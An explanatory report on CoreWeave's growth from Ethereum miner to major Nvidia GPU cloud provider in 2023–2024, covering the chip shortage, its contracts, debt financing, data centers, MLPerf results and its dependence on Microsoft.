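# CoreWeave and the surge in demand for AI computing, 2023–2024

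## CoreWeave before 2023 and the shortage of AI chips

CoreWeave is a cloud-computing company in Livingston, New Jersey, that rents out Nvidia chips for artificial intelligence work. Three commodities traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, founded it in 2017 to mine cryptocurrency, and it launched a cloud platform in 2020. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush for the kind of chip CoreWeave was already renting out. Its annual revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to the March 27, 2025 *Prospectus* for its public share offering. Observers still disagree about why it attracted so many customers and whether it financed its growth soundly.

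### GPUs, and why AI needs so many of them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at once. A computer's central processor handles many kinds of instructions, while a GPU is better at repeating one kind of calculation across a large amount of data, as drawing a video game's pixels requires. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made it easier to write other kinds of software for its GPUs.

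Large language models suit these chips very well. A model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters, which the computer multiplies over and over to process text. During training, developers adjust the parameters by showing the model text and correcting its predictions. Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference. Nvidia's main chip for both jobs was the A100 until its successor, the H100, reached cloud customers in late 2022. The H100, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the chip AI developers competed for in 2023 and 2024.

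A language model from CoreWeave's early history gives an idea of the scale. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, trained a model with 20 billion parameters on A100s that had 40 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone fills one of these chips, and training needs room for several more numbers per parameter. The team therefore spread each copy of the model across the eight GPUs of a single server, dividing its 44 layers into four consecutive groups and splitting the arithmetic inside each layer between two GPUs. Twelve servers each trained a copy on a different share of the text and kept exchanging results so that all the copies learned the same thing.

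Splitting the model solves the memory problem, and running twelve copies saves time. Each GPU sustained about 117 trillion operations per second. The team trained for 150,000 steps, each on about 3.15 million tokens (fragments of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so the whole run required roughly 5.7 × 10²² operations. One GPU at that speed would need about 15 years, and 96 would need about two months if nothing went wrong. The model was modest even then, since other developers had already trained models with more than 500 billion parameters.

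A cluster is a group of servers that work on one task, and large clusters are hard to build. A single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need around 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 fiber connections, by CoreWeave's estimate. Large clusters are also hard to keep running, because failures are frequent with thousands of chips and every failure wastes time on all the other chips. Developers save copies of the half-trained model as they go (EleutherAI published one for every 1,000 steps) and can restart from the last one. Albergotti (2025), in *Despite CoreWeave’s relentless pursuit of compute, questions remain about AI*, therefore overstates the problem a little in writing that the failure of one GPU would ruin an entire training run.

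Inference for a single user requires less hardware than training. The cheapest way to run GPT-NeoX-20B was on two high-end gaming cards or one professional card. Demand is high because a service with millions of users has to run many copies of its model at once, for as long as people use it.

### Renting instead of buying

Few AI developers own machines like these. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a policy paper on customer checks for cloud companies, Egan and Heim (2023) estimate that the computing used to train AI has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far faster than hardware became cheaper. Most developers therefore find it impractical to build and maintain their own data centers and rent computing instead.

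A cloud company that rents out chips buys them, houses them, powers and cools them, and replaces the ones that break. The customer sends in its programs and data over a network. CoreWeave charges per GPU per hour, and separately for storage, per gigabyte per month. A developer that holds 1,000 GPUs for 30 days pays for 720,000 GPU-hours. Customers can rent on demand, paying for the hours they use, or reserve capacity for years ahead. The chips stay in the provider's building, and as Egan and Heim point out, the provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can shut off access at any time.

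The largest sellers of cloud computing are called hyperscalers, usually meaning Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They built their clouds for websites, databases and online shops, and sell hundreds of services besides GPUs. A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI. The research firm Gartner defines neoclouds as "cloud providers built specifically for AI and high-performance workloads" and forecasts that they will take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*).

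The term "neocloud" is used loosely, and sources differ on whether it covers CoreWeave. The Information's *Why CoreWeave Is The Best Neocloud Buy* groups the company with Nebius of Amsterdam and Iren of Australia. Some other press coverage contrasts it with neoclouds because it gives clients whole clusters to themselves. In its prospectus, the company prefers "AI Hyperscaler", printed with a trademark sign. The prospectus glossary defines a hyperscaler as any provider able to deliver computing "at massive scale", which is broad enough to include CoreWeave. In the ordinary sense of the term, CoreWeave is a neocloud, though an unusually big one.

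### From Ethereum to the cloud

CoreWeave began as a hobby for Intrator and Venturo, who worked at Hudson Ridge Asset Management, a New York firm that bet on natural gas prices. According to a company history CoreWeave published in 2021, they bought a GPU in 2016, set it on a pool table in a lower Manhattan office and mined their first block of Ethereum. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network that then paid new coins to whoever won a computing contest for the right to add the next block of transactions to its ledger. GPUs were good at this contest, and miners with more of them could expect to earn more coins.

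The founders formed The Atlantic Crypto Corporation in September 2017 and moved the machines to a garage in New Jersey. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018 and 2019, other miners had to sell their equipment, and Atlantic Crypto bought it cheaply. Its stock grew from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands, spread over seven sites. According to The Stack's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, a spring 2023 profile, the operation was at one point the largest Ethereum miner in the United States.

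The founders started looking for other uses for their GPUs while mining was still profitable. In 2019 they bought a business that rendered computer graphics for individual customers, and that December they renamed the company CoreWeave. They launched the cloud platform in 2020. Venture capitalists turned them down. Venturo, speaking to Albergotti, recalled being told, "You're not hardware. You're not software." He also credited the mining years, when the company ran its chips in dusty, barn-like buildings, with teaching it to cope with constant breakdowns.

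In its 2021 history, CoreWeave said that it had chosen its hardware with future computing work in mind as well as current income. That fits its purchases, and the choice mattered a good deal in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining and miners' GPUs lost their main source of income. But CoreWeave does not seem to have expected the AI boom. Intrator told Goldman (2024), in *An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion*, that he and his co-founders had regarded AI as one of several possible markets and had not realized how large it would become: "I would argue that no one understood it." His account fits CoreWeave's publicity, which in early 2022 still advertised visual effects, batch processing, streaming and blockchain work alongside machine learning.

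### The first AI customers

One of CoreWeave's earliest customers ran a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. The founders heard about it from an acquaintance whose friend needed to run inference for the game. Venturo told The Stack that this showed them a gap in the market, because small companies could not get large numbers of GPUs at affordable prices for work that rises and falls with the number of users.

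EleutherAI is the best-documented early user of CoreWeave's GPUs, though it was probably not a paying customer. CoreWeave built a cluster of A100s in 2021 and worked with EleutherAI to train GPT-NeoX-20B on it. Black and colleagues thank four members of CoreWeave's staff, including Venturo and McBee, for "providing the GPUs and computing infrastructure that made this project possible". The announcement by EleutherAI (2022) describes the GPUs as "generously provided" and refers to "compute donors".

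To thank CoreWeave, EleutherAI delayed the free download of the model for seven days in February 2022. During that week, the public could use the model through GooseAI, a paid inference service. CoreWeave had launched GooseAI at the start of that week as a joint venture with Anlatan, the maker of the AI writing service NovelAI (CoreWeave, 2022). CoreWeave had also shown that it could support the complete training of what was then, as far as its makers knew, the largest openly available language model of its type. The training used 96 GPUs, a small cluster by later standards, so it is stronger evidence of CoreWeave's competence and useful connections than of its ability to build large clusters.

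CoreWeave made a much larger bet in the summer of 2022, when it committed about $100 million to the new H100, as The Wall Street Journal reported a year later. The reported order was more than six times the company's 2022 revenue of $16 million. On November 7 CoreWeave announced that it was among the first to offer the H100, along with Amazon and Google. On December 6 it announced $100 million from Magnetar Capital, an investment manager that had already backed it in 2021, to expand its supply of GPUs for rent, as reprinted in AIwire's *CoreWeave Secures $100M to Expand NVIDIA HGX H100 GPU Offering* (2022). ChatGPT's release on November 30, at the start of the boom, came months after the chip order and six days before the Magnetar announcement.

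### How the shortage came about

GPUs had also been hard to get before 2023. EleutherAI blamed part of its "year-long odyssey" on months of shipping delays during the general chip shortage of 2021, which also held up cars and game consoles. The shortage that began in 2023 had a narrower cause, a sudden increase in orders for one company's most advanced AI chips.

ChatGPT changed what developers and investors thought a language model was worth. Researchers already knew that models improve predictably as they grow, which Black and colleagues cite as one of the main results of the preceding years. Before ChatGPT, this was mostly a reason for a few well-funded laboratories to train bigger models. Afterwards, there was visible public demand for the product, and anyone who wanted to compete had a reason to buy as much computing as they could finance. Companies raised money faster than they could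 get hardware. In the spring of 2023, Venturo described companies that had not existed two months earlier and now had $500 million of venture capital, but could not launch anything until they had secured GPUs. Venturo was selling GPUs and so had an interest in describing demand as high, but his customer count had also grown from roughly 300 to about 1,300 in a year.

The established companies were also buying chips to train new models, to run the ones they had already released, and, in the case of the hyperscalers, to rent to cloud customers. So several groups of buyers, including some of the richest companies in the world, wanted the same chips at once.

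Nvidia designs its GPUs but relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them, so it could not simply make more. To assemble an H100, TSMC mounts the processor and several stacks of very fast memory side by side on a thin silicon base that carries data between them, a step known as advanced packaging. In 2023, packaging limited output more than production of the processors did. TSMC had sized its packaging lines for much smaller orders, and new lines take many months to equip. Only a handful of suppliers made the memory.

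Most of the new demand was for the same few Nvidia products, even though AMD sold GPUs, Google had its own AI processor, and Amazon had designed chips for both training and inference. Developers had spent more than a decade writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and far more of them knew Nvidia's system than any other. Venturo called this "a huge moat" for Nvidia. Companies in a hurry to train their first model were reluctant to rewrite their software for unfamiliar hardware.

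An H100 cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2023, and buyers who had not ordered early could wait for months. At an assumed price of $30,000, the $100 million that CoreWeave reportedly committed in 2022 would have paid for about 3,300 chips, before any spending on servers, cables or buildings. By the end of 2024 CoreWeave was running more than 250,000 GPUs, most of them from the Hopper generation. By comparison, GPT-NeoX-20B had been trained three years earlier on 96 older GPUs.

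### How it eased

The shortage has no clear end date. Packaging capacity grew, and waits for the H100 began to shorten in early 2024, but supply was still tight. In May 2024, Daniel Newman, chief analyst at the research firm Futurum, called GPUs "a scarce commodity" in an interview with Goldman. He also asked what would happen to CoreWeave's business once chips were easier to get. Nvidia then released the H200, followed by the Blackwell generation, and buyers competed hardest for those newer chips. By late 2024, developers could get H100s more easily than in mid-2023, but they might still have to wait for the best chip available.

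By then, a buyer who had the chips might also lack the electricity to run them. Large clusters need hundreds of megawatts, and a new power connection can take longer to arrange than a shipment of GPUs. In its March 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave called access to electricity "a major bottleneck" for AI and said it expected this to continue.

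## How CoreWeave grew from $16 million to $1.9 billion in annual revenue

CoreWeave's annual revenue grew about 120-fold between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, it went from renting out most of its computing by the hour to selling nearly all of it under multiyear contracts. The figures below are from CoreWeave's prospectus. Those for data centers, GPUs and power are for the end of each year.

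| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.8 million | $228.9 million | $1,915.4 million |
| Data centers | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| GPUs | over 17,000 | over 53,000 | over 250,000 |
| Active power (electricity the sites already receive), in megawatts | about 10 | over 70 | over 360 |
| Share of revenue from committed contracts | 20% | 88% | 96% |

Revenue grew much faster than the number of chips, which rose about 15-fold. In 2022 CoreWeave's revenue was less than $1,000 for each GPU it held at the end of the year. In 2024 it was roughly $7,500, although many of the chips had been in use for only part of the year. Active power per GPU also more than doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.4 kilowatts. The likely reason is that the 2022 fleet still consisted largely of older, cheaper chips, while the 2024 fleet was mostly Hopper GPUs.

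CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose throughout 2024, from $189 million to $395 million, $584 million and then $747 million. Fourth-quarter revenue was more than three times the total for 2023. But the increase from one quarter to the next shrank over the year, from $207 million to $163 million.

New customers accounted for about 88% of CoreWeave's revenue growth in 2023, when the company turned its sales effort from start-ups to a short list of very large buyers. In 2024, more than 95% of the growth came from existing customers. Three of its five largest contract customers signed for more capacity within a year of their first purchase, adding about $7.8 billion to their contracts. CoreWeave needed few salespeople for this and spent $18 million on sales and marketing in 2024, about 1% of revenue. Microsoft accounted for 62% of that year's revenue, according to NBC San Diego's *AI cloud provider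 CoreWeave files for IPO*.

### Forecasts made in 2023

In an interview for VentureBeat's *CoreWeave came out of nowhere*, McBee put CoreWeave's revenue at $30 million for 2022 and $500 million for 2023, with nearly $2 billion already contracted for 2024. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Secures $2.3 Billion in Debt Financing, Challenges for AI Compute* dates the interview to July 2023. CoreWeave's 2024 revenue came within about 4% of $2 billion, but its 2023 revenue was less than half of McBee's forecast. Sacra's *CoreWeave at $2B revenue* also overestimated 2023 revenue, putting it at $465 million, about twice the audited amount.

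Late installation probably explains much of the shortfall, because CoreWeave cannot count revenue from a contract until the chips are running. At the end of 2023, it had $2.3 billion of equipment it had acquired but not yet put into service, compared with $1.3 billion of computing equipment in service.

McBee's figure of $30 million for 2022 is harder to explain, because the year was already over when he spoke and the audited accounts show only $15.8 million. He may have been counting signed contracts or customer payments, which can differ widely from accounting revenue.

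### One contract, from signing to the last bill

Most of CoreWeave's committed contracts are take-or-pay, meaning customers reserve a certain amount of computing and pay for it whether or not they use it. The contracts typically last two to five years, averaged about four years at the end of 2024, and usually fix the hourly price per GPU for the whole term.

CoreWeave's customers normally pay part of a contract's total value in advance when they sign. These prepayments averaged 15% to 25% of contract value across its active contracts. On a hypothetical four-year contract worth $480 million, or $10 million a month, a typical customer might prepay 20%, or $96 million.

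CoreWeave orders the chips and other equipment at about the same time and pays its suppliers on delivery. Installation then takes around three months. Once the system is running, CoreWeave records $10 million of revenue a month and bills the customer at the end of each month. The customer pays these bills in cash for a little over three years. The $96 million it paid at the start then covers the last nine or ten bills, so CoreWeave collects no cash in the final months of service. In some contracts, CoreWeave credits the prepayment against the first bills instead.

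In 2023 CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.8 billion in cash, eight times its revenue, mainly because new customers were paying in advance. At the end of that year it owed customers $2.0 billion worth of computing for which they had already paid or been billed, and a year later it owed them $4.1 billion worth.

Take-or-pay terms protect CoreWeave if a customer needs less computing than it expected. They protect CoreWeave much less from its own delays, because many contracts start only when it delivers the capacity. When it calculates future revenue, CoreWeave also allows for late deliveries and for credits it may owe customers when the service is unavailable.

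CoreWeave described its purchasing as "just-in-time": it typically orders systems only once it has a contract for them. It seems to have adopted this practice during the boom. When it reportedly committed $100 million to H100s in the summer of 2022, it probably didn't yet have customers for most of the chips. Committed contracts were bringing in only about $3 million a year at the time, and it held very little in customer prepayments.

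When a contract ends, CoreWeave keeps the equipment and can rent it out again, under another contract or by the hour. It reported doing this with its A100s. Revenue from hourly rentals grew from about $13 million in 2022 to about $77 million in 2024, but most of the customers who paid by the hour already had contracts and needed extra chips for a short time.

### What customers had already signed for

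The contracts that CoreWeave signed in 2023 added little to that year's revenue, but they made a large increase in 2024 likely. At the end of 2023, the company had $9.9 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are the value of services it had contracted to provide but not yet delivered. This was 43 times its revenue for the year.

CoreWeave expected to turn 41% of this amount, or about $4.1 billion, into revenue during 2024 and 2025, another 40% during the next two years and the rest by the end of 2029. Less than half of the $4.1 billion, or under about $2 billion, probably came in 2024, because CoreWeave was still installing chips and could deliver more in 2025. Contracts signed during 2024 may have made up some of the difference between that and the $1.9 billion CoreWeave reported for the year.

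CoreWeave earns revenue from a signed contract only once the chips are running. The $2.3 billion of uninstalled equipment was a good sign for 2024, whatever its effect on the 2023 results. Installation took about three months, so much of the equipment should have started earning money in the first half of 2024, and revenue did more than double between the first quarter and the second.

By the end of 2024, CoreWeave's remaining performance obligations had risen to $15.1 billion. It had delivered about $1.8 billion under committed contracts during the year, so it must have added roughly $7 billion of new ones. CoreWeave expected about $8.2 billion (54%) of the total to become revenue in 2025 and 2026. It warned investors that the total would rise in steps and might sometimes fall, because a few very large contracts made up so much of it. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, CoreWeave took in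 $2.58 billion, more than in all of 2024, and had a backlog of $104 billion, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026).

### Borrowing against chips and contracts

CoreWeave had to buy the equipment for a cluster before the monthly payments began, and a prepayment of 15% to 25% did not cover the cost. It borrowed most of the difference through delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders agree on a maximum amount in advance and the borrower takes the money in parts. CoreWeave drew the money as it bought chips for particular contracts.

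CoreWeave set up a separate subsidiary for each of its two large loans. Each subsidiary owns the chips and the right to the customer's payments, and it pledges both to the lenders. It repays the loan every quarter from those payments, and CoreWeave can use the money left over. If the subsidiary fails to pay, the lenders can claim its chips, its contracts and the subsidiary itself. CoreWeave also guarantees both loans in full, so the separate subsidiaries do not protect the rest of the company from a default.

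The 2023 loan, signed on July 30, was for up to $2.3 billion. Magnetar Capital and the investment firm Blackstone led it, and CoreWeave (2023) named BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle among the other participants. CoreWeave said it would use the money for chips, new data centers and staff. According to its later prospectus, the loan went toward computing equipment. CoreWeave had borrowed the full amount by the end of 2024, and the average interest rate was about 14.1% at the end of both 2023 and 2024.

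The 2024 loan, signed on May 16, was for up to $7.6 billion, with Blackstone and Magnetar again in the lead. CoreWeave had drawn $3.8 billion of it by the end of the year, at an average rate of about 10.5%. For this loan, the interest depends on who is renting the chips. CoreWeave pays a market benchmark rate plus a margin, as follows:

| Customer whose contract the loan finances | Margin over the benchmark |
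|---|---|
| Certain named customers with an investment-grade credit rating | 6.0 percentage points |
| Other investment-grade customers | 6.5 percentage points |
| Customers without an investment-grade rating | 13.0 percentage points |

An investment-grade rating means that a credit agency considers a company fairly unlikely to default. A customer without one therefore costs CoreWeave an extra $6.5 million to $7 million in interest each year for every $100 million it borrows. The customer's rating also affects how much CoreWeave can borrow against the chips. The lenders also limit customers without an investment-grade rating to 35% of the expected contract payments behind the loan.

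The average rates suggest which customers the money was serving. The 2023 loan carried a margin of about 9.6 points at the end of 2024, which implies a benchmark of about 4.5%. Subtracting that from the 10.5% on the 2024 loan leaves a margin of about 6 points, the lowest in the table, so nearly all the money drawn by then must have gone to chips for the named investment-grade customers. The lower rate on the 2024 loan is therefore stronger evidence of lenders' trust in those customers than of their trust in CoreWeave.

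CoreWeave also arranged a $1 billion term loan, a $650 million credit line that it had not used by the end of 2024, and about $1.3 billion of financing from an equipment maker. These and the two large loans brought its total debt commitments to $12.9 billion.

### Share sales

In May 2024, the month of the $7.6 billion loan, CoreWeave sold about $1.2 billion of new preferred shares at $38.96 each. Magnetar, already one of its main lenders, bought $350 million of them. In the previous round, which began in April 2023 and included Nvidia as an investor, CoreWeave had sold shares for $5.58 each.

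In October 2024, existing CoreWeave shareholders sold $651 million of shares to other investors at $47 each. The sale did not finance the company's growth, because CoreWeave received only about $1 million, from employees exercising stock options. The three founders and people or entities connected with them sold about $253 million of the shares. A similar sale in December 2023 totaled $643 million, at $15.50 a share.

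CoreWeave's valuation also rose quickly. SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave reportedly planning secondary sale at $23B valuation* (2024) puts it at $7 billion in December 2023 and $19.1 billion in May 2024, and reports that a sale at $23 billion was under discussion that September.

In 2023 CoreWeave raised about $1.8 billion from lenders and investors, almost exactly as much as its operations brought in. In 2024 its operations brought in $2.7 billion, while lenders and investors provided $7.5 billion. Customers' advance payments had covered a large part of the early expansion, but by 2024 CoreWeave was relying mostly on borrowed money.

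### Finding buildings and electricity

CoreWeave rented most of its data centers. It paid rent and its share of the running costs, including electricity, and worked with the owners to adapt the buildings for AI. Dense racks of GPUs need heavier power equipment than ordinary servers do, and they often need liquid cooling. Renting left more money for chips. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $9.1 billion of computing equipment on its books, compared with $384 million of data center equipment and improvements to rented buildings.

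The rise from 3 data centers to 32 is only a rough measure of this expansion, because CoreWeave counted all or part of any facility that it leased or owned and that was already receiving power. One of the 32 might be a few rooms in a building shared with other companies. Active power is a better guide to size, and it averaged about 3 megawatts per site at the end of 2022 and 11 megawatts two years later.

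The definition may also explain why the prospectus lists 10 data centers at the end of 2023, when CoreWeave had said in announcing the $2.3 billion loan that it expected to have 14. Some sites may have been late, and others may have been ready except for their power connection. The loan announcement also mentioned a new $1.6 billion data center in Plano, Texas. Most of that sum was probably for the computers, since CoreWeave had only $29 million in data center equipment and building improvements at the end of 2023.

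By the end of 2024, CoreWeave had contracts for about 1.3 gigawatts of power, of which only about 28% was active. It expected to bring the rest into use over the following years. It had also signed leases, mainly for data centers, that would start in 2025 and 2026 and cost about $15 billion over terms of five to sixteen years.

A single company, the bitcoin miner Core Scientific, accounted for more than 500 megawatts, or about 40%, of the contracted power. Its mines already had the large power connections that AI companies were struggling to get. In June 2024 CoreWeave offered to buy the company for about $1 billion. Core Scientific's board rejected the offer as too low, and CoreWeave remained its tenant.

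CoreWeave also expanded into Europe. It opened a headquarters in London in May 2024 and started with five sites in the United Kingdom, Spain and Sweden. In June it announced a further $2.2 billion investment in Spain, Sweden and Norway. By the end of the year, the company had sites in 15 American states and 881 employees in total.

### Was CoreWeave the leading neocloud?

CoreWeave had far more revenue than the other neoclouds for which figures exist. Lambda, an American company that sold GPU workstations before it began renting out chips, first expected nearly $600 million in revenue in 2024 and later told investors it would be closer to $400 million, according to Sacra's *Lambda Labs*. CoreWeave's revenue was almost five times the lower figure.

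Comparing the two companies' total revenue understates CoreWeave's lead over Lambda in cloud computing, because Lambda was still selling hardware. Asplund estimates in *Lambda's IPO* that in mid-2024 Lambda was making about $250 million a year from its cloud business and about $150 million from hardware. CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to nearly $1.6 billion a year, about six times Lambda's cloud sales.

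Nebius was smaller still. The investment research firm Zacks reported that Nebius expected revenue of $500 million to $700 million in 2025. Even the top of that range is little more than a third of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue.

Crusoe is harder to compare because it was private and did not publish audited results. CoreWeave, a rival, listed it with Lambda among its "smaller" competitors, which is probably fair. The label "leading neocloud" therefore fits CoreWeave in 2024 by size, but less well if it suggests a broad customer base. Without Microsoft, CoreWeave's revenue that year would have been about $730 million, still more than Lambda's but by a much smaller margin.

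## Three explanations of why customers came to CoreWeave

CoreWeave attributes its growth to running AI work better than the general-purpose clouds did. A second explanation is that it had Nvidia chips when few other companies could supply them. A third is that most of the growth came from Microsoft, which was renting capacity that its own data centers could not yet provide. All three may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for what happens once chips are easier to buy. Better quality would give customers a reason to stay, but those who came for spare capacity may leave once they have built their own.

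### Better service

CoreWeave argued in its prospectus that the hyperscalers' general-purpose clouds are a poor fit for AI. Intrator compared his cloud to a Maserati and his competitors' to minivans, according to *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (Garfinkle, 2025).

One difference is virtualization. A general cloud normally runs software called a hypervisor, which divides a physical server into several virtual machines so that different customers can share it. The hypervisor uses some of the server's capacity and can slow communication between chips. Companies that train large models rent whole servers and have little need to divide them, so CoreWeave lets their programs run directly on the hardware, which is known as bare metal.

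CoreWeave also wrote software called Mission Control to test machines before customers get them and monitor them afterwards. If a server shows signs of trouble, CoreWeave can replace it, which matters most in long training runs.

According to the prospectus, developers typically get only 35% to 45% of the calculations their GPUs could theoretically perform, and better software could recover some of the rest. EleutherAI's training run on CoreWeave's early cluster was in the same range, at roughly 37% of the A100's rated maximum.

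CoreWeave was also quick to install new chips. Its H100s became generally available in March 2023, according to *MLPerf Results*, a company post from that June. Microsoft previewed its own H100 service in March too, but most customers had to wait until August. A lead of a few months was valuable during the shortage, but it may not have lasted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that his company had needed about 90 days to get a new Atlanta data center ready for customers' work, about as long as CoreWeave's installations took.

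### The eleven-minute training test

CoreWeave's best-known evidence of quality comes from MLPerf, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In June 2023, MLPerf included a large language model for the first time, a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The score is the time an entrant takes to complete a small part of a full training run. A CoreWeave cluster finished in 10.9 minutes, which CoreWeave described in its prospectus as a record and "29 times faster than the next best competitor".

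The entrants used very different numbers of chips. The times below are from Nvidia and Intel, and the last column multiplies each time by the number of chips.

| Entrant | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | 3,584 H100s | 10.9 | 651 |
| Nvidia | 768 H100s | 44.8 | 573 |
| Nvidia | 512 H100s | 64.3 | 549 |
| Intel | 384 Gaudi2s | 311 | 1,990 |

The "next best competitor" was almost certainly Intel, whose time was 28.5 times as long as CoreWeave's. CoreWeave used 9.3 times as many chips, and each chip did about 3.1 times as much work per minute as one of Intel's, which together account for the whole difference. The advantage per chip came mainly from Nvidia's hardware and software, since Nvidia's H100 systems were generally 3.6 times as fast per chip as Intel's Gaudi2 systems, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reprinted by StatNano (2023). CoreWeave's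 advantage per chip was smaller than that because very large clusters lose some time to communication.

A comparison between equal numbers of H100s is more useful. Nvidia and CoreWeave also entered a run on 768 of CoreWeave's GPUs, which performed almost identically to Nvidia's own system of that size. Going from 768 GPUs to 3,584 gave 89% of the ideal increase in speed. CoreWeave could therefore build a large cluster that worked about as well as Nvidia's own, which few companies had shown they could do by mid-2023. But Nvidia supplied much of the software for the joint entry.

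The test could not show whether CoreWeave was faster than the hyperscalers, because none of them submitted results for the language-model part. MLCommons lists Azure, Microsoft's cloud, among the 16 submitters in that round, but Azure's results were for other tests.

Microsoft entered the language-model test five months later. *Azure sets a scale record in large language model training* reports that Microsoft completed the same task on 10,752 H100s using virtual machines. Nvidia gives the time as 4.01 minutes, against 3.92 for its own bare-metal system with the same number of chips. If the two systems were otherwise alike, virtualization slowed Azure by about 2%. A difference of that size is worth something on a contract of several hundred million dollars, but it is too small to explain why so many customers went to CoreWeave.

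MLPerf also leaves out much of what CoreWeave was selling. A test that lasts a few minutes is little guide to how well a provider handles broken machines during a training run of several weeks. In March 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis rated GPU clouds on reliability, security, support and other practical matters. It placed only CoreWeave in its highest tier, with Azure one tier lower, and did the same that November. These ratings are better evidence of good service than the MLPerf record. But SemiAnalysis published them after CoreWeave had signed the contracts behind its growth, and customers in 2023 had much less evidence to judge by.

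### Access to scarce chips

During the worst of the shortage, a cloud company with H100s to rent could find customers even if its service was ordinary. CoreWeave had H100s early and in large numbers. Venturo said in June 2023 that customers had historically been unable to get more than 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs from one provider in one place, and that CoreWeave was building sites with more than 20,000.

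CoreWeave's ties to Nvidia may have helped it get GPUs. Nvidia made all of CoreWeave's GPUs, invested $100 million in the company in April 2023, and was also one of its customers, so it had several reasons to want CoreWeave to succeed.

Nvidia's stake was fairly small. At $5.58 a share, $100 million would have bought about 18 million shares, or nearly 4% of the total implied by CoreWeave's late-2024 share price and valuation. Garfinkle puts the stake at 1.21%. That figure may be Nvidia's share of the votes, because the founders held a special class of stock that gave them 83% of the voting power.

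Nvidia also had a strategic reason to favor small clouds. Amazon and Google were designing AI chips that could replace Nvidia's, and Microsoft announced one of its own in November 2023. CoreWeave used only Nvidia GPUs, as its customers' contracts required. If more clouds like CoreWeave survived, Nvidia would depend less on customers that were also becoming competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in February 2024 that the company did its best to allocate chips fairly.

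Purchases in 2024 do not settle whether Nvidia gave CoreWeave special treatment. Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips that year, more than twice as many as the next-largest customer, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia reported in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024). Microsoft evidently remained Nvidia's biggest buyer despite designing its own chip. But CoreWeave's fleet grew by about 200,000 GPUs in the same year, some of which it had bought in 2023. That is a remarkable number for a company with less than $2 billion in revenue, and not far below the most that Nvidia's second-largest customer could have bought under Omdia's estimate. Still, CoreWeave had borrowed heavily to pay for the chips, so it may not have needed special treatment to get them.

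CoreWeave reportedly ordered its first H100s well before Nvidia invested, which also suggests that the investment was not the original reason for CoreWeave's supply of chips. That early order is enough to explain the first deliveries. The investment could have helped with later ones, and it probably also reassured lenders and customers.

In its prospectus, CoreWeave said it had no long-term agreement guaranteeing it capacity from any supplier. It bought equipment through individual purchase orders, and suppliers could raise their prices at short notice. Three suppliers accounted for 90% of its purchases in 2023 and 76% in 2024. The prospectus does not name them, but they probably included companies that build Nvidia's chips into complete servers.

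This rules out a formal guarantee of supply, but Nvidia could still have given CoreWeave informal priority. In 2023 CoreWeave signed contracts worth billions of dollars that it could fulfill only if Nvidia kept delivering chips. That would have been reckless without good reason to expect deliveries, although a long record of paying for large orders might have been reason enough.

Nvidia's later support was more explicit. In September 2025, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, it agreed to pay through April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. In January 2026 it invested another $2 billion. By then Nvidia clearly wanted to keep CoreWeave growing, but these agreements came too late to have attracted the customers of 2023 and 2024.

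### Microsoft's overflow

In June 2023 CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources, that Microsoft had agreed to spend potentially billions of dollars on CoreWeave's infrastructure over several years. Both companies declined to comment. CRN's *Microsoft’s CoreWeave Deal ‘Adds AI Pressure’ To AWS, Google* (2023) repeated the report and quoted an unnamed executive at a firm that worked with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He said the deal gave Microsoft "more ways to get those Nvidia GPUs" and would probably help power OpenAI's models.

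OpenAI was a large part of Microsoft's capacity problem. OpenAI, whose main backer was Microsoft, trained and ran its models in Azure data centers, where it competed with business customers for capacity, according to CFO Dive. Microsoft reacted to ChatGPT by leasing data centers much faster than its rivals from early 2023 to mid-2024. It also contracted for billions of dollars of extra capacity from CoreWeave and Oracle, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. A new data center can take more than a year to build, but CoreWeave could provide working GPUs sooner. How much of the rented capacity served OpenAI is not public.

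Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue rose from 35% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, as its spending grew from about $80 million to $1.19 billion. This $1.1 billion increase was about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue growth for the year. Most of the remaining third must have come from other existing customers, because new ones added very little.

CoreWeave's customer base therefore became much more concentrated as the company grew. In 2022 its largest customer accounted for 16% of revenue. The three largest together accounted for 41% that year and 73% in 2023, and in 2024 the top two alone accounted for 77%. The prospectus does not name the second-largest customer of 2024, which supplied about 15% of revenue.

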